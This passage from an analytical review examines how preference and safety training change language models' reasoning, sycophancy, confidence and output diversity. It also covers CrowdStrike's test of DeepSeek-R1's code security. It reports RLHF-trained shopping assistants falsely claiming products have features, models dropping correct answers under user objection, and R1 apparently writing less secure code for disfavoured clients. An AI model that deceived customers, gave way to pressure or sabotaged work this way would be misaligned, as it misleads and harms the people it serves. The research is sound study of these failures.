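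When the model being trained criticised its own answers, it followed the charter better than when Qwen3.6-27B criticised them, but it lost roughly 3% on mathematics. The developers chose Qwen3.6-27B as the judge for that reason. Both methods had the same goal, so the loss in mathematics depended on the source of the criticism.

### Preference training after verifiable rewards

In Apertus, mathematics prompts during DPO may have preserved what the model had learned from RLVR. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained with SFT, RLVR and then RLHF. The team had the reward model score only the response, not the thinking, so that the model could develop its own ways of reasoning. Reasoning ability still declined when RLHF followed RLVR. The team calls the loss slight but gives no figure, and says the developers of Qwen3 saw a similar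 pattern.

The derivation in the previous section would allow this loss, since a score for the response also trains the thinking that precedes it. But the loss has at least two other possible causes. One is forgetting, since a model that stops training on mathematics while its weights keep changing may lose some of its skill whatever the new reward is. The other is the penalty for drift. The team used no such penalty in RLVR, but in RLHF it applied a fairly strong one that kept the model close to the SFT checkpoint, which predates RLVR. Such a penalty pulls the model back towards the way it reasoned before RLVR improved its reasoning, and would do so even if the judges' scores were perfect.

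To fix this, the team trained on both rewards at once, mixing RLVR and RLHF samples in every batch, and reports that this preserved the gains of both. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, using pretraining text instead of verifiable problems. The fix doesn't show which of the three possible causes was responsible, because regular practice with checked answers would counteract all of them.

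### Six algorithms on the same models

Developers can also choose among many algorithms for preference training, and that choice might matter more than the preferences do. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six algorithms to three small models, using versions of one preference dataset, UltraFeedback. The six were DPO, GRPO, PPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, SimPO resembles DPO but needs no reference model, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT.

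They then scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in eight categories, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The table shows the change from the starting model in the mathematics score, then in the reasoning score, both on a ten-point scale.

| Algorithm | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.25, +1.00 | −0.50, −0.45 | +0.30, +0.25 |
| GRPO | +0.30, +0.40 | 0.00, −0.25 | +0.10, −0.75 |
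| DPO | −0.20, +0.45 | +0.35, 0.00 | +0.40, −0.20 |
| SimPO | −0.10, −0.60 | +0.40, +0.25 | −0.45, −0.70 |
| KTO | −0.10, −0.50 | −0.45, −0.30 | +0.45, −0.40 |
| ORPO | −0.45, +0.05 | −5.50, −3.20 | −1.90, −1.55 |

ORPO stands out because it sharply lowered Llama's scores in every category, including mathematics (from 8.25 to 2.75) and writing (from 6.70 to 1.70). A drop this broad suggests that the training run broke the model, so we can learn little from it about reasoning in particular. ORPO did hardly any harm to SmolLM3.

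Across the fifteen combinations of algorithm and model that exclude ORPO, mathematics scores rose by an average of 0.05 points and reasoning scores fell by 0.12. None of these algorithms improved both scores for all three models or lowered both for all three. PPO gave SmolLM3 the largest gain in the table but made Llama worse.

These scores don't reliably rank the algorithms. Sinha and colleagues count 80 turns per model across eight categories, so each score rests on very few ratings, and differences of half a point could easily be chance. The ratings also come from a language model, which may reward polish over correctness, as GPT-4o did in the previous section. The developers of the starting chat models had already post-trained them, so the experiment measures the effect of additional preference training. That training was also light, because it used LoRA, a method that adjusts only a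 small set of added weights.

### The safety tax

The largest losses in this literature come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safety examples rather than preference training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen chat model, to refuse harmful requests. The training ran for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 examples. It used no comparisons between answers and no reward model, so the results are not direct evidence about preference training. They are relevant because people often cite the safety tax as proof that alignment harms reasoning.

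Huang and colleagues compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain includes a long chain of thought before the answer. The table gives results for the main model, s1.1-32B, in percent. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and the last column is the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

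| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal reduced the model's average score by almost half and left it worse than the chat model it came from. On GPQA, the other two reasoning models lost about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's average by 7 points, but it also removed much less of the harmful behaviour.

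The difference between the datasets suggests that the damage comes from the written reasoning in the examples and has little to do with refusing. SFT also trains a model on the thinking in its examples, so five passes through a thousand examples of brief, identical thinking may teach it to think briefly even on competition problems, where it will then do badly.

### What an avoidable loss implies

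Later work supports this. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety examples do damage because other models or people wrote them, in a style unlike that of the model being trained. So they had that model rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words before training on them. They kept the original where the rewrite was too long or drifted into commentary on the task.

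They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, using four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The model averaged 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after ordinary SFT on DirectRefusal, and 48.7% after SFT on the rewritten examples. The share of safe responses was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones, so the model learned to refuse nearly as well with a much smaller drop in its average score. With a dataset called R1-ACT, rewriting raised the average from 21.1% to 42.3% without changing the share of safe responses. With a third dataset, STAR-1, it raised the average by only 3.4 points. The loss was larger when the training data was further from the model's own way of writing. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so much of what a thousand examples do to a model may be unnecessary for safety.

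Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, take a different route, through the direction of each update. Let $J_r$ be the model's expected score on benign reasoning problems, and let θ₀ and θ be its weights before and after safety training. They define the safety tax as

$$T_r=\max\big(0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)$$

Their training mixes safety prompts with reasoning problems. Call the gradients of the two losses $g_s$ and $g_r$, and the step size η. To a first approximation, adding the safety part to one update lowers the reasoning score by

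$$-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$$

When the inner product ⟨*g_s*, *g_r*⟩ is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and safety training does not harm reasoning. When it is negative, the gradients conflict, so Sun and colleagues subtract from *g_s* the component that opposes *g_r*. The remaining gradient does no harm to reasoning at first order. In their own evaluation, the method made models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters safer without loss of general reasoning.

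If developers can teach the same refusals with a much smaller drop in scores, then refusing does not in itself require worse reasoning, and the size of the original drop reflects the examples and the method. A lower score after alignment is therefore weaker evidence that alignment and reasoning conflict. The loss is still real, because the model that scored 18.5% had changed in some way that made it much worse at mathematics, and a developer who uses such data will ship a worse model.

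Xie and colleagues started again from the undamaged model, so their result shows that the loss was avoidable but not whether the damaged model still had its old skills. If a prompt or a few training examples brought the skills back, that would suggest a change in how the model uses them. If only full retraining did, that would suggest a change in the skills themselves.

In mixed training, the size of the tax also depends on the baseline. Suppose that training on some reasoning problems alone would have raised a model's score by five points, but the score rises by only one when safety prompts are mixed in. The tax is zero by the definition above, because the model is no worse than when it started, but it is four points relative to training on the reasoning problems alone. When developers report that a joint recipe preserves reasoning, as NAVER's team does, they could mean either that the score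 did not fall or that it rose as much as it would have without the safety prompts.

### How to read a small fall

Most reported changes are much smaller than those from DirectRefusal. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly before preference training and 385 afterwards, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Suppose also that 10 of the 15 lost answers are refusals, perhaps to chemistry questions that mention explosives. The marking program counts these as wrong because it has no category for refusals.

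Leaving out the 10 questions it refused, the model got 390 of 490 right before training (79.6%) and 385 after (78.6%). Refusals accounted for two thirds of the apparent loss in ability. To find out whether the model can still solve the refused questions, a researcher would have to reword them and ask again.

Then there is chance. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

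$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{500}+\frac{0.77\times 0.23}{500}}\approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points. The observed fall of 3 points is barely larger than that, and a 95% interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. For a difference of one point to reach twice its standard error, each run would need some 12,800 questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000, whereas one year's AIME has 30. With thinking on, the small Apertus model's results on AIME 2024 were 3.3%, 0%, 16.7% and 23.3% after its four stages, which is to say one problem, none, five and seven.

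Assuming independence tends to overstate the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions. If the model lost 15 correct answers and gained none, the standard error is only about 0.8 points and the fall is well beyond chance. If it lost 45 and gained 30, the net change is the same, but the standard error is 1.7 points and the fall could again be due to chance. Distinguishing these cases requires question-by-question results, which a table of percentages does not contain.

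Answer format can distort benchmark scores more than chance does. When Xu and colleagues compared Apertus with other models on questions about diagrams, one competitor scored 15.8%. It had answered in sentences about three quarters of the time, and the marking program accepted only a bare letter. A more tolerant program gave the same answers 64.3%. Preference training often encourages fuller, more conversational replies, so a strict program can make a change in style look like a loss of ability. Test settings can matter as much. For the finished 8B Apertus model on HumanEval, a coding test, Xu and colleagues report 85.5% in their comparison of stages, 68.8% in their comparison with other models, and 26.2% with thinking on. With thinking off, no stage of training changed the model's HumanEval score by more than three points.

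Token limits cause similar trouble for models that think at length, because a model that runs out of tokens never gives its answer. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the thinking and the answer combined. Under that limit, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary chat model of its size, and the limit probably cut off many of its answers. Under such a limit, training that shortens the thinking can raise a score without improving the reasoning, and training that encourages checking can lower the score.

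Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can hide a loss of reasoning ability. If the questions leaked into the pretraining data, the model may repeat memorized answers before and after preference training, and so keep the same score even if its reasoning gets worse. If they leaked into the preference data, the score may rise. Xu and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with their tests before DPO, but developers can filter only data they can inspect, which excludes the pretraining data of most models.

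Even a perfectly measured score can stay the same while the model changes a great deal. A model that scores 80% will still score 80% if it loses 45 correct answers and gains 45 others. Averages over many tests hide even more change. In a separate experiment with SFT, Xu and colleagues compared training on examples with and without written reasoning. The average over 16 text benchmarks hardly differed, but when thinking was turned on, the examples with reasoning had raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points and lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points.

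These tests score only the final answer, so they also can't detect whether a model reaches the same answers in a different way after training. It may have stopped checking its work on problems where the check finds no error, or learned to guess the answer and fill in the steps afterwards. The questions are also neutral, so the tests don't detect errors that appear only when a user hopes for a particular answer.

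## Behavioural tests of judgment, agreement and confidence

Researchers test for errors that depend on what a user hopes to hear by keeping the facts the same, varying what the user wants or says, and comparing a model's judgments before and after training. Other experiments measure how sure a model is of its answers, how much the answers vary, and how well they match people's choices.

### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

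An experiment with a shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found one of the largest changes. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks the assistant which has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt lists the products' features, which the customer can't see. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied one entry in that list, so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it.

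They ran the scenarios on two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model then classified what each reply claimed about the feature. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

| Fact in the prompt | Claims the product has it | Says it is unknown | Claims the product lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
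| Not stated | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

After RLHF, the model told most customers that the product had what they wanted, whatever the prompt said. The association between the fact and the model's claim, measured by Cramér's V (0 is none, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Llama-2-7B changed similarly. In one of its scenarios, the prompt did not give the screen type of two televisions. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7B told the customer this and offered to look for others. Afterwards, it suggested that both might have deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are selling points of OLED screens.

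Liang and colleagues call the starting models base models, but those models' sample replies already read like a chat assistant's, so they had probably been through some post-training. The comparison therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF than one starting from true base models would.

### Does the model still track the truth?

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. If they are right, RLHF changed something near the output, either a late decision or the readout, and left the computation that finds the fact intact.

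Their evidence is a comparison of the model's claims with its beliefs. To estimate a belief, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and read off the probability of the first token of its answer. This gives a number *p* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a claim that the product has the feature and *y* = 0 for a claim that it doesn't, they define a Bullshit Index:

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,\qquad r(p,y)=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

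Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, σ_p is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of positive claims. An index near 0 means claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on them. The formula uses the absolute value because a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would be lying, and lying also requires keeping track of the truth. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

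The index also rises when a model needs less evidence to make a positive claim, so it can rise without the model becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims the feature whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although belief still determines every claim. Something like this may have happened to the shopping assistant. Even after RLHF, its claims still varied with the facts: it made a positive claim 98% of the time when the product had the feature and 68% of the time when it didn't.

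The measure of belief is also less direct than its name suggests, because it is the probability of an answer to a different question in a different format. If the model gives the right option, it can still find the fact in its prompt when asked plainly, which is good evidence against a general loss of ability. But this doesn't show that the model represented the fact while writing to a hopeful customer, since the customer's wishes could have changed the computation only in that conversation.

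The results from the scenarios with no information are also hard to explain if the model knows the truth but fails to report it, because the prompt contains no fact to report and any positive claim is invented. The model lost the habit of admitting that it did not know, and the odds of a positive claim grew by a factor of about 21, compared with about 16 when the product lacked the feature.

Much of the effect's size is due to the reward. Customers who can't see the products' features are pleased to hear that the cheapest product has the feature they want, so false claims scored well. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating. Ordinary preference training covers many kinds of prompts, and for many of them a judge can spot a false answer.

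The same training had a smaller effect on broader tests. Liang and colleagues counted replies with empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims or paltering (misleading people with true statements). RLHF increased these by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shop, but by 8 to 10 points on a test with 100 kinds of assistant and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. Paltering in the shop also became nearly twice as harmful, measured by the estimated loss in value of what the customer went on to choose.

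### Giving way to a user's opinion

In tests of sycophancy, the pressure comes from an opinion the user states. Yao and colleagues gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each answer letter. They measured the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one as

$$\mathrm{gap}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

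The push of a sentence is how much it shrinks this gap. The same push can change an answer when the gap is small but not when it is large.

This matters for comparisons between stages because post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. Yao and colleagues therefore compared answers with similar leads.

Base models already gave more weight to some speakers than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". In ten selected comparisons of this kind, each tested on four datasets per model family, the more influential speaker was the same for the released model and its base in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect did not depend on who was speaking. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of the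 professor's statement.

Larger differences appeared when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty, and almost none of the fifth they were most certain of. Released chat models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. As in the retraining experiments described earlier, the effect of preference training varied in direction. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint gave way most and DPO reduced the tendency, but in OLMo 2 the tendency to give way grew at every stage.

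Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models adopted the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they adopted it on 61% to 100%. OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints changed all the answers they were most confident in. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the opinion as evidence would change its answer less often when it was more confident. Qwen2.5's chat model showed that pattern, changing only about a quarter of the answers it was most confident in.

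The jump could come from a change in how the model interprets the conversation. Chat training may teach a model that a user who objects to an answer wants a different one, and the model may then supply it without reconsidering the question. A change in how the model weighs evidence can't easily explain the jump, because the user's sentence contains the same evidence in both positions. The experiment records only a single answer letter, so it doesn't show what happens when a model reasons in writing before it replies.

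### Which questions a model gives way on

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from 30 training lines, each running from a base model to a released model. They used 240 short moral accounts, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagreed, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

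At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark that contained no disagreement. Huang and Cai therefore counted only the additional changes that pressure caused.

By this measure, most models already shifted their answers towards an opposing opinion before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points when instruction data was added in the later part of base training. In the first version of Apertus 8B, it rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. The effect typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released model, rising in some models and falling in others.

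This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected. But those models had answered factual questions themselves, and a base model may be less likely to keep a moral verdict that someone else wrote for it. The choice of models may also matter, since Yao and colleagues did not test OLMo 3, where the jump came with instruction data.

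Two models can give way equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai measured how strongly pressure moved each model on each account, and tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts this pattern in the released model. Some accounts are unstable even without pressure, so they first predicted the released model's pattern from the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure. They then added its pattern under pressure and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared:

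$$I=1-\frac{\text{error with the pattern under pressure}}{\text{error without it}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the pattern under pressure adds nothing to the prediction. The study compared six released models with their own earlier checkpoints and with sibling models, which other developers or recipes had produced from the same base. For opposing opinions, a model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98, the best sibling 0.44, and the base no more than 0.15. In the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own chat model, which shares the base Llama 3.1 8B.

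The high scores for DPO checkpoints are partly expected, because DPO comes late in training and leaves little time for further change. The improvement in score from SFT to DPO is a better guide to the effect of preference training. Across all types of pressure, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.92 for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, but only from 0.89 to 0.91 for OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons at length. So preference training did a lot to determine where the Instruct model gives way to pressure, but very little for the Think model.

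Siblings often give way on different accounts, so post-training must affect how a model handles particular cases under pressure, rather than just adding a general inclination to agree. It may have changed how the model judges those cases, or which wordings set off agreement. A sibling is therefore a poor substitute when checking a model before release. In Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the accounts that looked most sensitive at the DPO stage were among the most sensitive in the final model, compared with 50% of those on a sibling's list.

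### Similarity to human judgment

Comparing models with people is another way to detect a shift in judgment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They measured the probability that base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families assigned to each response the participants gave.

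Base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. On average, instruction-tuned models did worse than base models by 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning models by 0.14. These effects are small but have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap increased from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

A model could score worse on this test just by becoming more confident. The test penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's choice. If 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that gives A 99% has an average penalty of 1.39, even though both rate A as more likely. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked how often the option the model rated most likely matched the participant's choice. This figure fell after post-training,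 which would not have happened if post-training had only sharpened the probabilities. Post-training must therefore have changed which option the models rated most likely in some of the experiments.

The change may well be an improvement. The gap was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning, and people often reason badly in experiments designed to reveal reasoning errors. A model that stops making a common human mistake will predict people less well. Binz and colleagues cite work in which early language models showed human-like cognitive biases, while newer models with more post-training answered more rationally. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the biases a base model picks up from human text.

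These results are some of the broadest evidence that post-training affects judgment, since they cover hundreds of experiments and don't depend on a user applying pressure. They provide little evidence about preference training in particular, because the comparison doesn't separate it from the rest of post-training.

### Confidence in wrong answers

The larger leads that Yao and colleagues found would do no harm if they grew only on questions the model gets right. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined confidence on questions that models get wrong. They asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The table shows their results for the Tülu 3 family. The share of confident answers that were wrong is calculated from the first two columns.

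| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.1% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 852 in the final one, but most of the additional confident answers were correct. The last column is more informative because it shows that confidence also became a less reliable sign of a correct answer. SFT produced the largest relative rise. DPO and RLVR added to it, although RLVR uses no preferences. The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so differences in length can't explain the trend.

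The researchers removed the chat format to test whether it caused the increase in confident errors. The Mistral-7B chat model made 1,630 confident errors with its usual chat template and 864 with a bare question, while the base model made 63. The format explains part of the increase, and the trained weights seem to explain much of the rest. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the printed prompt for the base model includes two solved examples that the bare question lacks.

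The paper also attributes the growth in confidence to the mathematics of DPO. For a given preference pair, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no idea which answer is true. But the slope also shrinks quickly. By the time βΔ reaches 5, it is less than 1% of β. When the researchers put a ceiling on the gap, confident errors in Mistral-7B fell by only 2.4% after one pass through the preference data, compared with 35.3% after eight. Unlimited growth may therefore be a problem mainly when developers train for a long time on the same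 pairs.

These figures need some caution because the paper's accuracy tables are inconsistent. In one, Mistral-7B's accuracy on two sets of questions combined falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while in another it rises on each set separately. The stage-by-stage counts are at least consistent with each other, and they change in the same direction as the growing leads that Yao and colleagues measured in the same model family.

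### A narrower range of outputs

Greater confidence in one answer leaves less probability for the alternatives, which narrows the range of texts a model is likely to write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured that range with a branching factor. They calculated the model's uncertainty at each token as the entropy of its probabilities. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy, so a value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as when choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

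Post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Most of the main results compare base Llama models with finished chat models. For OLMo 2, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) uses the DPO checkpoint as the aligned model, which excludes the later RLVR but still combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

Other measurements show the effect of each training stage separately. In OLMo 2, the lead of the model's top answer grew at SFT, DPO and RLVR on all four of Yao and colleagues' datasets. For Tülu 3, *The Alignment Paradox* gives the entropy of the first token of factual answers, which corresponds to about 38 equally likely tokens in the base model, 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each roughly halved the number.

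A narrower range may not mean a different way of reasoning. Yang, Li and Holtzman think that alignment mostly steers a model onto paths that the base model already contained. When they began a base model's response with a few words in the style of an aligned model, its branching factor also dropped sharply. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but choosing among existing paths can still change the verdict a model reaches, as the worked example of the two lines of reasoning showed.

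The branching factor also doesn't separate variety in wording from variety in reasoning. If a model always opens with "Sure" and then considers every side of a question, its branching factor will be low at the start even though its reasoning is varied. A model can also raise its branching factor by phrasing the same argument in many ways. To measure a loss of variety in reasoning, researchers would have to sort many responses to the same problem by method and count how many methods remain after each stage of training.

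### Changed reasoning, reporting or reading

In all these experiments, a changed answer could have at least three explanations. The model may have assessed the evidence differently. It may have reached the same assessment but reported something else. Or it may have understood the prompt differently, for example by taking an objection as a request to revise. Better controls can help show which explanations are more likely.

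| Control | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the same fact in another format | Whether the model can still work it out when asked plainly | Multiple-choice questions in Liang and colleagues |
| Replace the objection with a neutral remark | Whether any further message unsettles the answer | Huang and Cai |
| Mention an option without endorsing it | Whether the word alone has an effect | Yao and colleagues |
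| Compare answers with equal leads | Whether a difference reflects confidence or the user's influence | Yao and colleagues |
| Move the same opinion to a later turn | Whether its place in the conversation matters | Yao and colleagues |
| Exchange or remove the chat template | Whether the format causes the change | *The Alignment Paradox* |

A researcher could combine these controls in the example of the snack box seller, who hopes for a profit but loses money on every box. Suppose a model calls her plan profitable after preference training but not before. The researcher could keep her hopeful message but change the final question to ask how much she makes or loses per box. If the model correctly answers that she loses $4, it can still do the subtraction in that context, and the error occurs in going from that result to the verdict.

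The researcher could also add a sentence in which the seller asks for an honest forecast even if the news is bad. If the model then gives the right verdict, it had probably treated her original message as a request for encouragement. Another version could ask how many boxes she should order to make the most money, to which the right answer is none. A model that had worked out that the plan would lose money but avoided saying so might still recommend a small order, whereas one that had misjudged the plan would probably recommend a larger one. Running all of these versions on the checkpoints just before and just after preference training would show which responses that stage had changed.

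Even a full set of such tests couldn't show whether the model had already worked out the profit per box when it called the plan profitable. Each new question starts a new computation, so a correct answer shows what the model can work out when asked.

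## Restricted topics and their effects on other tasks

Some assistants have restrictions on particular subjects. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models avoid or deny facts about sensitive events in Chinese politics, and many chat models deny that they are conscious. To test whether such a restriction affects other work, researchers can give a model an unrelated task, such as writing code for a payment page, and vary only whether the prompt mentions the restricted subject. If the code is worse when it does, the restriction affects more than the answers its developers wanted to control. The earlier worked example suggests that training a model to deny something should disturb its reasoning more than training it to refuse to discuss it.

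Any effect is hard to attribute to preference training because developers rarely publish how they created a restriction. The restriction may come from preference training, supervised fine-tuning examples, or pretraining text that presents a subject in only one way.

### Insecure code for Tibet

The best-known test of this kind is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company, which sells security software, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. Nearly all the prompts added an irrelevant detail about the client, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the prompt for each task and collected five answers to each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the published weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's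 app or online service could interfere. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

The Tibet prompt changed both the industry and the place. Code for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places like factories and waterworks, may be riskier wherever the systems are located. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that asks for a control system without naming a place. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's research, gives a figure for that case.

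| Client in the prompt | Vulnerable code | Difference from a control system with no place or group named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | −3.8 points |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | – |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | +4.4 points |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | +19.3 points |

If all these figures come from the same run, almost half of the 8.2 points came from the industry, and naming Tibet added the remaining 4.4.

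A difference of 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, and if we treat these as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points. The original 8.2 points are about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant in a single comparison. But there were 120 other versions to compare with the baseline, and about six of them would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. CrowdStrike reports that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet. It doesn't describe its statistical tests or mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

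CrowdStrike probably has better evidence than it has published. If it combined each place or group with 12 kinds of client, its list would contain 121 modifiers, and it would have 3,000 answers about Tibet alone. The difference between two averages based on that many answers would have a standard error of only about one point. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, because it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other work in Tibet. The Washington Post's account, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, supports this suspicion. It calls control systems the riskiest type of request and describes requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong as only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code.

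Using a language model as judge is a smaller problem than it may seem. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was right about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of them. Random errors of this size hide differences more than they create them. If the judge gets 9% of both secure and vulnerable answers wrong, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8.2. But the errors may depend on the client. Code for a Uyghur group may well contain the group's name, and a judge might mark such code more harshly. Eighty-five answers are too few to rule this out across 121 versions of the prompt.

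In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 was asked for PHP code for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code, which wasn't valid PHP, and wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". Without the detail about the client, it produced a secure version. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur group, and R1 built one whose administration page was open to anyone. When the request was repeated, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A site for a football fan club had milder flaws, but the comparison is loose because the Uyghur prompt was complex and deliberately combined many triggers.

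### A failed replication

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to repeat the result. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks with five answers to each. The pair also found no noticeable difference on yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, ordinary coding benchmarks, or 282 samples from a security test that checks code with a program instead of a language model.

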